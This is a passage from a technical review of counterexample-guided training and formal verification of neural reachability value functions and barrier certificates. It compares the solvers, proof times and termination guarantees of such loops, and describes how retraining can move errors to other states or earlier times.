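Solanki and colleagues report in detail one run on a double integrator, a point on a line with position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$, and acceleration as the control. The task is to find the states the point can reach within one time unit from the initial set $x_1^2+x_2^2\le 0.5$. The equation has the same form as before, but the initial set replaces the failure set.

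The network has one hidden layer of 16 sine units. An extra first layer supplies powers of the inputs, such as $t^2$ and $x^2$, so that a small network can fit the value function. In each round, 5% of the total error bound goes to the terminal condition and 95% to the residual.

| Round | Error bound | Training before the check | Duration of the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Certified |
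| 2 | 0.27 | none | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 3 | 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Certified |
| 4 | 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | Certified |
| 5 | 0.2187 | none | 237 s | Counterexample |

After round 5, further training could not bring the loss below 0.2187 even at sampled points, so the final certified bound is 0.243.

The checks took 9,898 seconds in total, almost ten times as long as the training in the table. A single counterexample refutes a bound, but proving it requires ruling out counterexamples everywhere in the domain. Rounds 3 and 4 checked the same network, but the tighter bound took twice as long to prove, probably because dReal had to examine the domain more finely.

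Only one counterexample led to an improvement. After 181 seconds of retraining, the network that had failed at 0.27 met a bound of 0.243. Solanki and colleagues did not repeat the retraining with uniform samples alone, so it is unclear how much the counterexample contributed.

The certified error bound of 0.243 is loose. The function that defines the initial set, $x_1^2+x_2^2-0.5$, is −0.5 at the centre and zero at the edge, so the bound is almost half of that range. An error of this size in that function could put the edge of the initial set anywhere between radius 0.51 and radius 0.86, when the true radius is 0.71. The larger disc has almost three times the area of the smaller one. A caption in the paper gives the initial radius as 0.25 instead, in which case the bound would be almost four times the squared radius.

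A larger network might fit the equation better but would also make the formula longer. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits how large a network they can use in practice.

### Checking a network with linear constraints

Yang and colleagues avoid nonlinear formulas by building everything from piecewise linear functions. Their networks use ReLU units, which output $z=\max(0,\hat z)$ for an input $\hat z$. If $\hat z$ lies between a negative lower limit $m$ and a positive upper limit $M$, four linear inequalities and a variable $q$ that is either 0 or 1 describe the unit exactly:

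$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge\hat z,\qquad z\le \hat z-m(1-q),\qquad z\le Mq.$$

Setting $q=1$ forces $z=\hat z$, which makes the unit active, and setting $q=0$ forces $z=0$, which makes it inactive. A unit whose input never changes sign needs no $q$.

To check the condition on successor states, the program then looks for a state $x$ in the domain with

$$V_\theta(x)\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad V_\theta(f_\pi(x))\le 0.$$

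This is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem for commercial solvers. A second program looks for failure states that the network classifies as safe. If neither program has a solution, both one-step conditions hold at every state.

These solvers need non-strict inequalities (≤ or ≥), so they can return a harmless state as a counterexample when both the state and its successor lie on the boundary. Yang and colleagues consider such cases rare, and slightly shrinking the learned safe set usually removes them.

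On a task with nonlinear motion, the first program contains two copies of the value network, one for $x$ and one for its successor, and the network that replaces the motion model. These three networks have 64 hidden units each, which gives 192 units and up to $2^{192}$, or about $6\times10^{57}$, patterns of active and inactive units. The solver searches these patterns without trying each one. It fixes some of the variables $q$, calculates what the remaining ones allow, and discards groups of patterns that cannot contain a counterexample.

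Running the faster search first saves most of this work. On Cart Pole, the final proof took 171.5 seconds, while all 2,400 iterations of search and retraining took 83 seconds. If every iteration had needed a verifier call as long as that proof, the calls would have taken almost five days. Calls that find a counterexample usually end sooner, but each returns only one state.

### Training networks that are faster to verify

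The proof time depends on how many linear pieces the networks have. Each piece corresponds to one pattern of active units, so Yang and colleagues estimated the number of pieces by counting the distinct patterns at a million random states. They found that the proof time grew roughly in proportion to this estimate, and therefore added a penalty, called activation pattern alignment, to the initial training of both the value network and the motion model.

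For each training state $x$, the program creates a neighbour $\tilde x$ by adding random noise. It then compares the input of every hidden unit at the two states. If $\hat z_k(x)$ and $\hat z_k(\tilde x)$ have opposite signs, the unit is active at one state and inactive at the other. The penalty for unit $k$ is

$$\frac{\min\{\hat z_k(x)\,\hat z_k(\tilde x),\,0\}}{\min\{\hat z_k(x)\,\hat z_k(\tilde x),\,-\epsilon\}},$$

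where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and training treats the denominator as fixed. The fraction is zero when the signs agree and, except for very small products, 1 when they differ. Its gradient pushes the two inputs towards the same sign. Units that already agree are unaffected, so the network keeps most of its ability to fit the value function.

Alignment reduced the number of pieces about fivefold in the motion models and fourfold in the value networks. The table gives the time for the final proof in seconds, and "limit" means that the run exceeded two hours without reaching one. Weight decay is a common penalty on large weights.

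| Task | State variables | No penalty | Weight decay | Pattern alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 2 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 30.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 2,597.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| Lane Keep | 4 | 202.4 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | limit | 141.0 | 2.9 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | limit | 133.2 | 171.5 |
| Point Mass | 4 | 1,216.6 | 61.2 | 48.2 |
| Robot Dog | 5 | limit | 1,043.9 | 311.9 |
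| Robot Arm | 6 | 178.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

On Quadrotor, a run without a penalty exceeded two hours, while a run with one ended in a proof that took 2.9 seconds. Weight decay gives much of the same benefit. It was faster than alignment on three tasks and nearly as fast on three others, but Yang and colleagues report that alignment kept a larger share of the safe states and fitted the motion models more accurately.

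The number of state variables alone does not predict the proof time. Robot Arm has the most, but its motion model is linear and adds no hidden units.

A stronger penalty also makes the network that replaces the true equations of motion less accurate, so a proof that finishes sooner can rest on a less accurate model of the real machine.

### Sampling whole regions of counterexamples

Each time the search misses a counterexample, the program makes a verifier call that cannot succeed. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* keeps the mixed-integer verifier but replaces the gradient search. Its program labels random states by whether they violate a one-step condition and trains an ensemble of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes and identify those where violations are likely. The program draws states from these boxes, tests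 each one exactly, and trains on those that fail. If the boxes yield too few, it also tests states close to known counterexamples.

The paper compares this with a gradient search on four of the tasks above and on RoboRacer, a new task in which a small car avoids obstacles. The figures are averages over three random initialisations.

| Task | Safe states kept, gradient search | Safe states kept, boxes | Total time, gradient search | Total time, boxes |
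|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Cart Pole | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| RoboRacer | – | 61.6% | timed out | 1,729 s |
| Robot Arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

The clearest gain is the larger safe set on Robot Arm. The full method reached a proof on this task in about 2,100 iterations. When the program drew states uniformly instead of from the boxes, it did not reach a proof within 5,000. On Cart Pole, the boxes fit the curved boundary poorly, and the safe set did not grow.

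The time savings are less certain. On Robot Arm, the standard deviation of the gradient search's time exceeds its mean. Yang and colleagues originally needed 859 seconds for that task and 255 for Cart Pole, less than either method took in the new comparison. Both methods in that comparison were tuned for a large safe set and few verifier calls, not for total time. The new paper describes the baseline's search only as projected gradient descent, so the baseline may lack boundary-guided backtracking.

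The RoboRacer experiments also show that a safety proof can leave out much of what affects collisions. The proof guarantees that the backup controller keeps the car inside the verified safe set, but only for a linear model with constant corridor widths. The simulation added disturbances to the corridor and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. In five runs, the backup controller collided four times and the ordinary controller collided every time. The complete safety filter had no collisions, but it also braked whenever the predicted state left the verified set, which the proof does not cover.

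### Dividing the state space

A mixed-integer solver divides the problem by the patterns of active units. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, can instead divide the state space. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier proves that a function $F$ is positive throughout a box of states. The verifier computes a linear function that stays below $F$ everywhere in the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, and if it is positive, $F$ is positive throughout the box. Otherwise the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the computation on each half, because a linear function can follow $F$ more closely on a smaller box.

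The function $F(x)=x^2-x+0.3$ is positive on the interval from 0 to 1, but interval arithmetic doesn't prove this directly. It bounds each term separately, using $x^2\ge 0$ and $-x\ge -1$, which gives only $F\ge -0.7$. Proving that $F$ is positive this way requires cutting the interval into 21 equal pieces. A linear bound can avoid this because it accounts for both terms containing the same $x$. The tangent to $x^2$ at the midpoint gives $x^2\ge x-0.25$, hence $F\ge 0.05$ on the whole interval.

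α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at the same time. It also handles sines, products and the derivatives of a network, so it is not restricted to piecewise linear functions. Like the loop of Yang and colleagues, it usually starts with a gradient search for counterexamples and begins to split boxes only if that search and a single bound on the whole domain fail to settle the question.

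Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, report that α,β-CROWN checked continuous-time Lyapunov functions 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they could verify. The Lyapunov condition they check contains the product of a network's gradient and the system's dynamics, as the Hamilton-Jacobi residual does.

Liu used α,β-CROWN on a Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for a pendulum with two state variables. A network with 400 hidden units took 132 seconds to check on one graphics processor, and the certified value error was at most 0.022% of the true value. With 800 units the bound fell to 0.014%, but the check took 654 seconds. The networks are much larger and the bounds far tighter than in CARe, but the problem is easier because its value function is smooth and does not depend on time, and there is no disturbance. Liu searched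 for the smallest bound that the finished network satisfies, and did not retrain the network on counterexamples.

The advantage of newer verifiers over mixed-integer solvers is less clear. Yang and colleagues chose the mixed-integer method because newer verifiers mainly target image classifiers and can be slower on small networks with few inputs. The enumeration paper tried both kinds of verifier on Pendulum, with 32 and 64 units per layer, and obtained proofs with each. The 2026 paper *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* seeks tighter bounds on each box by limiting the network's second and third derivatives.

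### Training on the verifier's own bounds

A network can have no counterexamples and still be hard to verify, because the computed bounds may be too loose to prove that none exist. Li and colleagues list this in their tutorial as a weakness of CEGIS, along with its need for a good starting network. In the 2025 work on stabilising controllers, counterexamples accumulated and training failed without a good start, so a separate stage produces a nearly working controller before the loop begins.

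Certified training addresses the loose bounds directly. α,β-CROWN's lower bound on each box is differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so gradient descent can raise it. If $\underline F_i$ is the lower bound on box $i$, the loss is the average of

$$\max(0,\,-\underline F_i)$$

over boxes that together cover the domain. The program splits any box whose bound stays negative. It can also keep training on individual counterexamples as an additional safeguard. On a quadrotor model that moves in two dimensions, the resulting network was five times faster to verify than one trained by CEGIS.

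### The largest systems verified

Robot Arm is the largest system for which Yang and colleagues and the enumeration paper prove a reachability value function correct. It has six state variables, about as many as a grid solver can handle. CARe's published run has two state variables plus time. Yang and colleagues cite proofs of related certificates for systems with up to eight state variables, but only for systems whose state consists of one quantity and its successive derivatives.

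The mixed-integer proofs do not account for disturbances, although a one-step check could. The tutorial by Li and colleagues includes a disturbance in such a check for Lyapunov functions by treating it as an extra input. Each component of the disturbance then adds a dimension to the verifier's search, as another state variable would.

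## When a refinement loop is guaranteed to end

Yang and colleagues reached a proof on all nine of their tasks, but they point out that nothing guarantees such success. A statement that a refinement loop "converges" can mean any of three things:

- **The loop stops.** After finitely many rounds, the search finds no more counterexamples.
- **It stops with a correct function.** The final network's error is below a chosen tolerance at every state, or the network at least has no false-safe states.
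- **Its error tends to zero.** With enough rounds, the error falls below any tolerance.

A loop with a weak falsifier stops as soon as the falsifier finds no counterexample, even if errors remain. A network of fixed size may pass at one tolerance but never at a smaller one, as in CARe's last round, where training stalled. A loop that halves its error every round never stops if its test allows no error.

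### A limit on the number of counterexamples

Under some conditions, a counting argument shows that a refinement loop must stop. Let $e(x)\ge 0$ be the size of the current network's error at state $x$, and call $x$ a counterexample if $e(x)>\varepsilon$. Suppose the program stores every counterexample it finds, and each round of retraining brings the error at all the stored states down to $\varepsilon/2$ or less. Suppose also that the error function is $L$-Lipschitz in every round, meaning that the errors at two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the states.

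If $x$ is a new counterexample and $y$ is a stored one, then

$$L\,\|x-y\|\;\ge\; e(x)-e(y)\;>\;\varepsilon-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

so the two are more than $\varepsilon/(2L)$ apart. A bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. To count them, measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm) and centre a small cube of side $\varepsilon/(2L)$ on each counterexample. These cubes do not overlap. If the state space is a cube of side $S$ in $n$ dimensions, they all fit inside a cube of side $S+\varepsilon/(2L)$, so their number is at most

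$$\left(1+\frac{2LS}{\varepsilon}\right)^{n}.$$

For $S=2$, $L=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit is $41^n$ counterexamples, which is 1,681 in two dimensions and about 4.7 billion in six. At one round per second, 4.7 billion rounds would take 150 years.

A better proof could not lower the limit by much. A network meets both conditions if its error is $\varepsilon/2$ at the stored counterexamples and rises away from them with slope $L$. With such a network, the loop runs for $40^n$ rounds if the search returns the points of a grid with a spacing just above 0.05, one at a time.

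In practice, loops need far fewer rounds because one update usually corrects the network well beyond a distance of $\varepsilon/(2L)$. On Robot Arm, which has six state variables, Yang and colleagues called the verifier only 15 times, although their faster search had already found and removed many counterexamples.

The limit applies to any search, including a falsifier. To conclude that the final network is accurate, the program also needs a verifier that finishes and finds a counterexample whenever one exists. To make the error tend to zero, the program has to repeat the process with ever smaller tolerances. Each halving of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the limit by almost $2^n$, which is 64 in six dimensions, and requires the network to fit the data twice as closely without a larger $L$.

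### How training breaks the conditions

Gradient descent does not guarantee that the error falls to $\varepsilon/2$ at every stored counterexample. The network may be too small, or training may settle at a poor solution. Yang and colleagues update their network on a random sample of the stored states, so an update can bring back an error at a state outside the sample. Sampling rules such as RAD and R3 do not keep a permanent store.

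Retraining can also make the error function steeper. Suppose the error is 0.2 everywhere on an interval of length 2 and the tolerance is 0.1. In round $k$, retraining lowers the error to 0.05 at the new counterexample but changes the network's output only on an interval of width $2^{-k}$ around it. These intervals have a total length of at most 1, so at least half of the original interval keeps its error of 0.2 forever. The network fits every stored counterexample, but the slope $L$ grows without bound and exceeds 300 by round 10.

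The limit is especially weak for the residual, because the residual contains the network's gradient and changes quickly wherever the network bends sharply. In example B, the residual has a slope of up to 1,000 near the origin. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula allows 200,001 counterexamples on the interval [−5, 5] at a single time. For a ReLU network, the residual can jump wherever a hidden unit switches on or off, so there may be no finite $L$.

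A program could enforce a fixed $L$ by limiting the network's second derivatives. But the network would then round off the kinks of the true value function, and might no longer reach an error of $\varepsilon/2$ near them.

### Repair as robust optimisation

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study when such loops end without assuming a common slope limit. They write the repair of a network as

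$$\min_\theta\; J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to } g(\theta,x)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } x\in X.$$

The function $g$ is negative at inputs where the network violates its requirement. For the one-step condition on successor states, for example, one could choose $g=\max\{-V_\theta(x),\,V_\theta(f_\pi(x))\}$, which is negative when the network classifies a state as safe and its successor as unsafe. The cost $J$ measures how well the network still performs its original task. This is a robust optimisation problem, with one constraint for each of infinitely many inputs.

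In each round, the program minimises $J$ subject only to the constraints at the stored counterexamples. A verifier then searches for an input that violates the requirement and adds any it finds to the store. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the resulting network is also optimal, because no network that meets all the constraints of the full problem can have a lower $J$ than the minimum under only some of them.

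Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends when $g$ is linear in the input and $X$ is a bounded region with flat faces. The worst violation of a linear constraint always occurs at a corner of the region. The region has finitely many corners, and once a corner is in the store, the constraint holds there in every later round. A box in six dimensions has 64 corners, so the loop ends after at most 64 counterexamples. The same argument covers a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron on a box, because its output only rises or only falls as each input increases.

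The termination guarantee does not extend to a whole network, where the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues leave open whether the loop always ends for neural networks on bounded input sets, the case that matters for reachability.

For unbounded input sets, they construct a loop that never ends. In its simplest form, with $[z]^+$ standing for $\max(0,z)$, the network has one weight $\theta$ and the problem is

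$$\min_\theta\;[-\theta]^+\quad\text{subject to } [\theta-x]^+ +[-\theta]^+\ge 1\ \text{ for every real } x.$$

The solution is $\theta=-1$, which has a cost of 1. Suppose the loop starts at $\theta=0$, where the cost is zero. The constraint violation reaches its maximum at every $x\ge 0$, and the verifier returns $x=0$. Both $\theta=-1$ and $\theta=1$ remove this counterexample, and the program chooses $\theta=1$ because its cost is zero. The verifier then returns $x=1$. The program next chooses $\theta=2$, then $\theta=3$, and so on, moving further from the solution in every round.

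A second construction has a bounded input set, and its outcome depends on which counterexample the verifier returns. The task is to find the smallest $\theta\ge 0$ with $\theta\ge x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. The answer is 1, and a verifier that returns the worst violation finds $x=1$ immediately. But a verifier may return any counterexample. Suppose it returns

$$\tfrac16,\ \tfrac14,\ \tfrac3{10},\ \tfrac13,\ \dots,\ \tfrac12-\tfrac1{N+2},\ \dots$$

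After each counterexample, the program raises $\theta$ to exactly that number, so the next number in the sequence is also a valid counterexample. The value of $\theta$ approaches 1/2 but never reaches it.

Here the slope is 1 and the interval is bounded, but retraining raises $\theta$ only just enough to remove each counterexample. If the program instead raised $\theta$ to 0.05 above each counterexample, successive counterexamples would be more than 0.05 apart, and the loop would end after at most 20 of them, with $\theta$ between 1 and 1.05. In reachability, this extra margin would make the learned safe set slightly smaller.

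Both verified reachability loops described earlier use this less demanding kind of verifier. Yang and colleagues omit the objective from their mixed-integer program because they have no preference among counterexamples, and dReal returns the first point it finds.

In practice, this seems to matter little. Boetius and colleagues used both kinds of verifier to repair image classifiers, aircraft collision-avoidance networks and other small networks. Finding the worst counterexample often reduced the number of rounds, but on the larger networks the extra time per call usually outweighed the saving. On the image classifier, a falsifier found counterexamples about ten times faster than the verifier that stops at the first one. Boetius and colleagues leave the question of why the loops end to future work. Many of the requirements they tested concerned small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, whereas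 a safe set has to be correct across the whole state space.

Even with a linear model, retraining can fail to find a solution that exists. One test used linear models that predict where a number is in a sorted list. Each requirement could fail only at the two ends of an interval, so Boetius and colleagues could list all the constraints and solve the problem exactly. Under the stricter of two error limits, the exact solution gave valid models in 72% of cases. A repair loop using gradient descent, limited to two rounds, did so in 58%, so it missed a possible repair in at least 14% of cases.

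### Making the last step convex

Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, obtain a guarantee by retraining only the last layer of the network. They work with barrier functions under a fixed controller $\pi$. With signs converted so that negative values mean unsafe, a barrier function $B$ has to satisfy

$$B(x)<0 \text{ on the unsafe set},\qquad B(x)\ge 0 \text{ on the initial set},$$

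$$B(f_\pi(x))\ge a\,B(x)\ \text{ everywhere},$$

for a fixed number $a\ge 0$. A trajectory that starts in the initial set then keeps a non-negative value and cannot enter the unsafe set.

At each state, these conditions are linear in $B$, so the average of two valid functions is also valid. The last layer of the network computes $B(x)=c\cdot\phi(x)+b$, where $\phi(x)$ contains the outputs of the last hidden layer. If the earlier layers are fixed, every state contributes a linear inequality on the weights $c$ and $b$. The valid weights therefore form a convex set defined by infinitely many inequalities.

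The search for valid weights uses a cutting-plane method:

1. Start with a box of possible weights. Its size does not matter much, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not affect the conditions.
2. Propose the weights at the analytic centre of the remaining region, the point where the product of its slacks in all the inequalities is largest.
3. Ask the verifier for a counterexample. If there is none, stop.
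4. Add the counterexample's inequality. It excludes the proposed weights, so it cuts off a large part of the region. Return to step 2.

When there is a single weight and each proposal is the midpoint of the remaining interval, each counterexample cuts that interval at least in half and never removes a valid weight. If the interval starts with length 2 and the valid weights fill a length of 0.01, at most seven proposals can fail, because an eighth failure would leave an interval shorter than 0.01.

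Choosing a central point also fixes the loop that got stuck below 1/2. Suppose $\theta$ may lie between 0 and 1.5, so the first proposal is 0.75. Any counterexample is larger than that, so the next midpoint is above 1.125 and is valid. The loop ends whichever counterexample the verifier returns, but it no longer finds the smallest valid $\theta$.

For the full method, Chen and colleagues prove that if the valid weights contain a ball of radius $r$, the number of rounds is at most of order

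$$\frac{\big(m(M+1)\big)^2}{r^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of inputs to the last layer and $m$ the number of outputs. The method allows several outputs because a group of barrier functions can prove safety in cases where a single function of the same form cannot. The bound counts weights, not states, so it does not grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A single verifier call still can.

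The guarantee depends on the fixed hidden layers. The theorem does not apply if no last layer makes the function valid, or if the set of valid weights is too thin to contain a ball. If the inequalities at the stored states have no common solution, no valid last layer exists, and the program retrains the whole network. This outer loop is not guaranteed to end.

In the experiments, each method was run eight times with different random seeds and a two-hour limit per run. The table shows how many runs produced a verified barrier function.

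| System | Verifier | With convex step | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, 2 variables | Mixed-integer | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Double integrator, 2 variables | α,β-CROWN | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | Mixed-integer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables | α,β-CROWN | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

The convex step helped in three of the four comparisons. But even on a system with two state variables, three of the eight runs with the mixed-integer verifier failed, because the guarantee covers only one step of the loop.

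The method also loses some generality because it requires $B(f_\pi(x))\ge a\,B(x)$ to hold everywhere, while a safe set only requires that safe states have safe successors.

Part of the argument carries over to value functions. For a fixed controller, consider functions $W(x,t)$ with

$$W\le l,\qquad \partial_t W+\nabla W\cdot f(x,\pi(x),d)\ge 0\ \text{ for every permitted } d.$$

These conditions are linear in $W$ at each state, time and disturbance, and no function that meets them exceeds the true value. A cutting-plane loop could therefore search for a last layer that produces no false-safe states. It might still return a function that is far too low, since the conditions do not require the safe set to be large. If the controller can choose its input freely, the conditions are no longer convex, because two valid functions may rely on different controls at the same state, and there may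 be no control that works for their average.

### When the samples depend on the network

Solvers such as Steer2Reach and those that use RAD choose new training points with the current network, so the training problem changes as the network learns. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of feedback. In its example, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and charges more interest, which makes the default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the data reflect the old model's decisions.

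Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data that result from a model with weights $\theta$. Repeated risk minimisation trains each new model to convergence on the data that its predecessor produced:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_k)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. A model is stable if retraining on its own data leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the process converges to a single stable model if three numbers satisfy

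$$\frac{\kappa\beta}{\gamma}<1.$$

The sensitivity $\kappa$ limits how far the data can move, on average, per unit of change in the weights. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the weights move. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the weights.

The condition follows from tracing a change in the weights through one round. If two sets of weights are a distance $q$ apart, the data they produce differ by at most $\kappa q$. This changes the gradient of the average loss by at most $\beta\kappa q$. Because the loss has curvature at least $\gamma$, its minimum moves by at most $\kappa\beta q/\gamma$. If $\kappa\beta/\gamma$ is 1/2, the distance to the stable weights at least halves in each round.

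An example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows what happens at the threshold. The data consist of a single number, $z=1+\kappa\theta$, and the loss is $-\beta z\theta+\gamma\theta^2/2$. With $\beta=\gamma$, retraining sets the new $\theta$ to $1+\kappa\theta$. Starting from zero, this gives:

| $\kappa$ | Values of $\theta$ in successive rounds | Stable value |
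|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | none |
| 2 | 1, 3, 7, 15, … | −1 |

For $\kappa=2$, a stable value exists, but retraining moves away from it. If $\gamma=0$, so that the loss is convex but not strongly convex, taking a single gradient step per round instead of retraining also moves away from the stable value, whatever the step size.

RAD shows the same behaviour in the earlier example, where the residual is $a$ in a hot spot that fills 1% of the domain and $b=1-a$ elsewhere. If the program uses no uniform share and trains to convergence between draws, each round changes the ratio $R=a/b$ to $99/R^k$, where $k$ is RAD's exponent. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between $\log R$ and its stable value by $k$. The process settles if $k$ is below 1 and alternates forever if $k=1$. The swings grow if $k=2$, with $a$ going from 0.99 to 0.01 and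 then to 0.999999.

A deep network does not meet the condition because its loss is not strongly convex in the weights. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, but swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives different weights that compute the same function. If the original weights minimise the loss, the swapped weights do too. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated risk minimisation has no convergence guarantee if any of its three assumptions fails.

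The sensitivity can also be unlimited, because when inputs have fixed bounds, the best control and the worst disturbance usually jump from one limit to the other as part of the network's gradient changes sign. In example A, the learned function is flat for $|x|<1.8$ with 2 time units left, so a tiny change in the weights can decide whether a simulated disturbance pushes the point left or right. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case in which such a discontinuous response leaves no stable model.

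*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses that are not convex in the weights, under different assumptions about how the data depend on the model. To apply this result to Steer2Reach, one would first have to show that its simulated trajectories meet those assumptions.

A stable network may be wrong, because any network is stable if its residual is zero at all the points the sampling rule selects for that network, however large the residual is elsewhere. A network that represented the true value function exactly would be stable under any sampling rule, since its residual would be zero everywhere.

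### Four ways a loop can fail

Yang and colleagues list four ways their loop can fail even when a valid function with a useful safe set exists. Each corresponds to a condition that the counting argument needs.

If the search keeps finding counterexamples, the program reaches its iteration limit before the verifier can start. Yang and colleagues suggest that the search may be too inefficient or the network may forget earlier corrections. Forgetting violates the condition that the network fits all stored counterexamples in every round. New counterexamples can also keep appearing close to old ones if retraining makes the network steeper.

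If the search finds no counterexamples but verification keeps failing, the search is incomplete, and the verifier has to supply the remaining counterexamples one at a time. This slows the loop but can't make it endless on its own, because the counting argument also limits how many counterexamples the verifier can supply. The loop can run forever only if retraining also fails to fit the stored states or keeps making the network steeper.

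**The verifier runs out of time.** The termination argument assumes that every check finishes. A mixed-integer solver would finish eventually, because it has only finitely many patterns of active units to examine, but a single check can take longer than any practical time limit.

**The safe set disappears.** Retraining excludes so many safe states that the network classifies every state as unsafe. Under the counting argument, which measures error against the correct function, each wrongly excluded state with a large enough error would be a counterexample. But the one-step conditions do not test those states, so the loop stops with an empty safe set, as it did on Robot Arm when nothing counteracted the shrinkage.

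## Whether retraining removes errors or moves them

Progress in a refinement loop is measured by the number of counterexamples the search still finds, but that number can fall to zero while the network still contains errors. Retraining may correct the network at the counterexamples but create similar errors at other states or at earlier times. It may also replace false-safe errors with false alarms, or leave errors in regions the search does not cover.

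### Errors that move to other states

Suppose that the safe states on a line from 0 to 10 are those between 2 and 8, and that a network classifies the states between 1.8 and 7.9 as safe. The states between 1.8 and 2 are false-safe. Retraining on them changes a weight, which shifts the whole learned function right by 0.2. The learned safe set now runs from 2.0 to 8.1, which corrects those states but makes the states between 8 and 8.1 false-safe. The next round shifts the function left by 0.1, which corrects the right end but makes the states between 1.9 and 2 false-safe again. Every later round likewise removes all its counterexamples but creates new ones at the other end, so 1% of the line is always false-safe.

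One can detect moved errors by running the old and new networks on the same random states and counting separately the states that the update fixed and those that it broke. In the second round, the update fixed 1% of the line and broke another 1%. Storing the counterexamples from both ends would also reveal the problem, because the learned interval is 6.1 long and cannot be shifted to fit inside an interval of length 6.

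Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Like neural value functions, they share weights between inputs, but they have no dynamics. *NeuRecover* (2022) compares its own repair method with an earlier one and with ordinary retraining. Retraining corrected the labels of many images but broke the labels of many others, even within a single class of the Fashion-MNIST clothing dataset. The paper calls this a "shuffling effect". Overall accuracy can stay the same when this happens. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) measures the side effect as "drawdown", the accuracy lost on other images. Its first test used SqueezeNet, which labelled only 18.6% of a set of difficult photographs correctly. With up to 752 of these photographs to repair, there was always a layer where the repair caused less than 6% drawdown, though changes to earlier layers could cause much more. A modified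 form of fine-tuning had very low drawdown but fixed few of the labelling errors.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to remove the known faults and may introduce new ones.

*Inverse-Dirichlet Weighting Enables Reliable Training of Physics Informed Neural Networks* (2021) comes closer to DeepReach because it studies networks trained on differential equations. It examines the common practice of training on measurements alone first and adding the equation later. On a turbulence problem, the network lost what it had learned from the measurements when the two objectives had fixed, equal weights. Weights that adapted to each objective's gradients largely prevented this. Reachability solvers also change objectives partway through training, for example when fine-tuning on counterexamples replaces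 the Hamilton-Jacobi loss, but the experiment did not involve a safety boundary.

The closest evidence concerns controllers. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that fixing the trajectories from some starting states can break those from others. Its algorithm divides the starting states into regions and uses a verifier to identify the ones that already work. It then repairs the others one by one by randomly perturbing the controller's weights, with a barrier in the objective to protect the working regions. All the protected regions still passed verification afterwards. The algorithm repaired 81.4% of the failing regions for an underwater vehicle but only 23.5% for Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to climb a hill. The low figure may mean that the regions need conflicting weights,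 or just that random perturbation is a poor way to search for repairs.

Repairs can have side effects even when a controller has no shared weights. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, repair controllers that assign one action to each cell of the state space, so patching one cell leaves the actions in all other cells unchanged. But the new action sends trajectories into different cells later, and these may contain actions that nobody had checked in combination. The algorithm therefore repeats its reachability analysis from the earliest time step that the patch affects.

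The size of this effect is unknown for learned reachability value functions. Yang and colleagues name forgetting as a possible reason for a loop that never finishes, but they count counterexamples and the safe states kept, not the states where each update introduces a new error.

### Errors that move to earlier times

An error near the terminal time $T$ spreads backward to all earlier times, and its correction must spread backward too. In the earlier example, the learned front stands still for the last 0.1 time units before $T$ and therefore lags by 0.1 at all earlier times. Suppose each round of retraining corrects another 0.1 time units, working backward from $T$, and leaves the network unchanged at earlier times. On a horizon of 2 time units, the front at the start still lags by 0.1 after 19 rounds, with 2% of the interval false-safe. The twentieth round corrects it.

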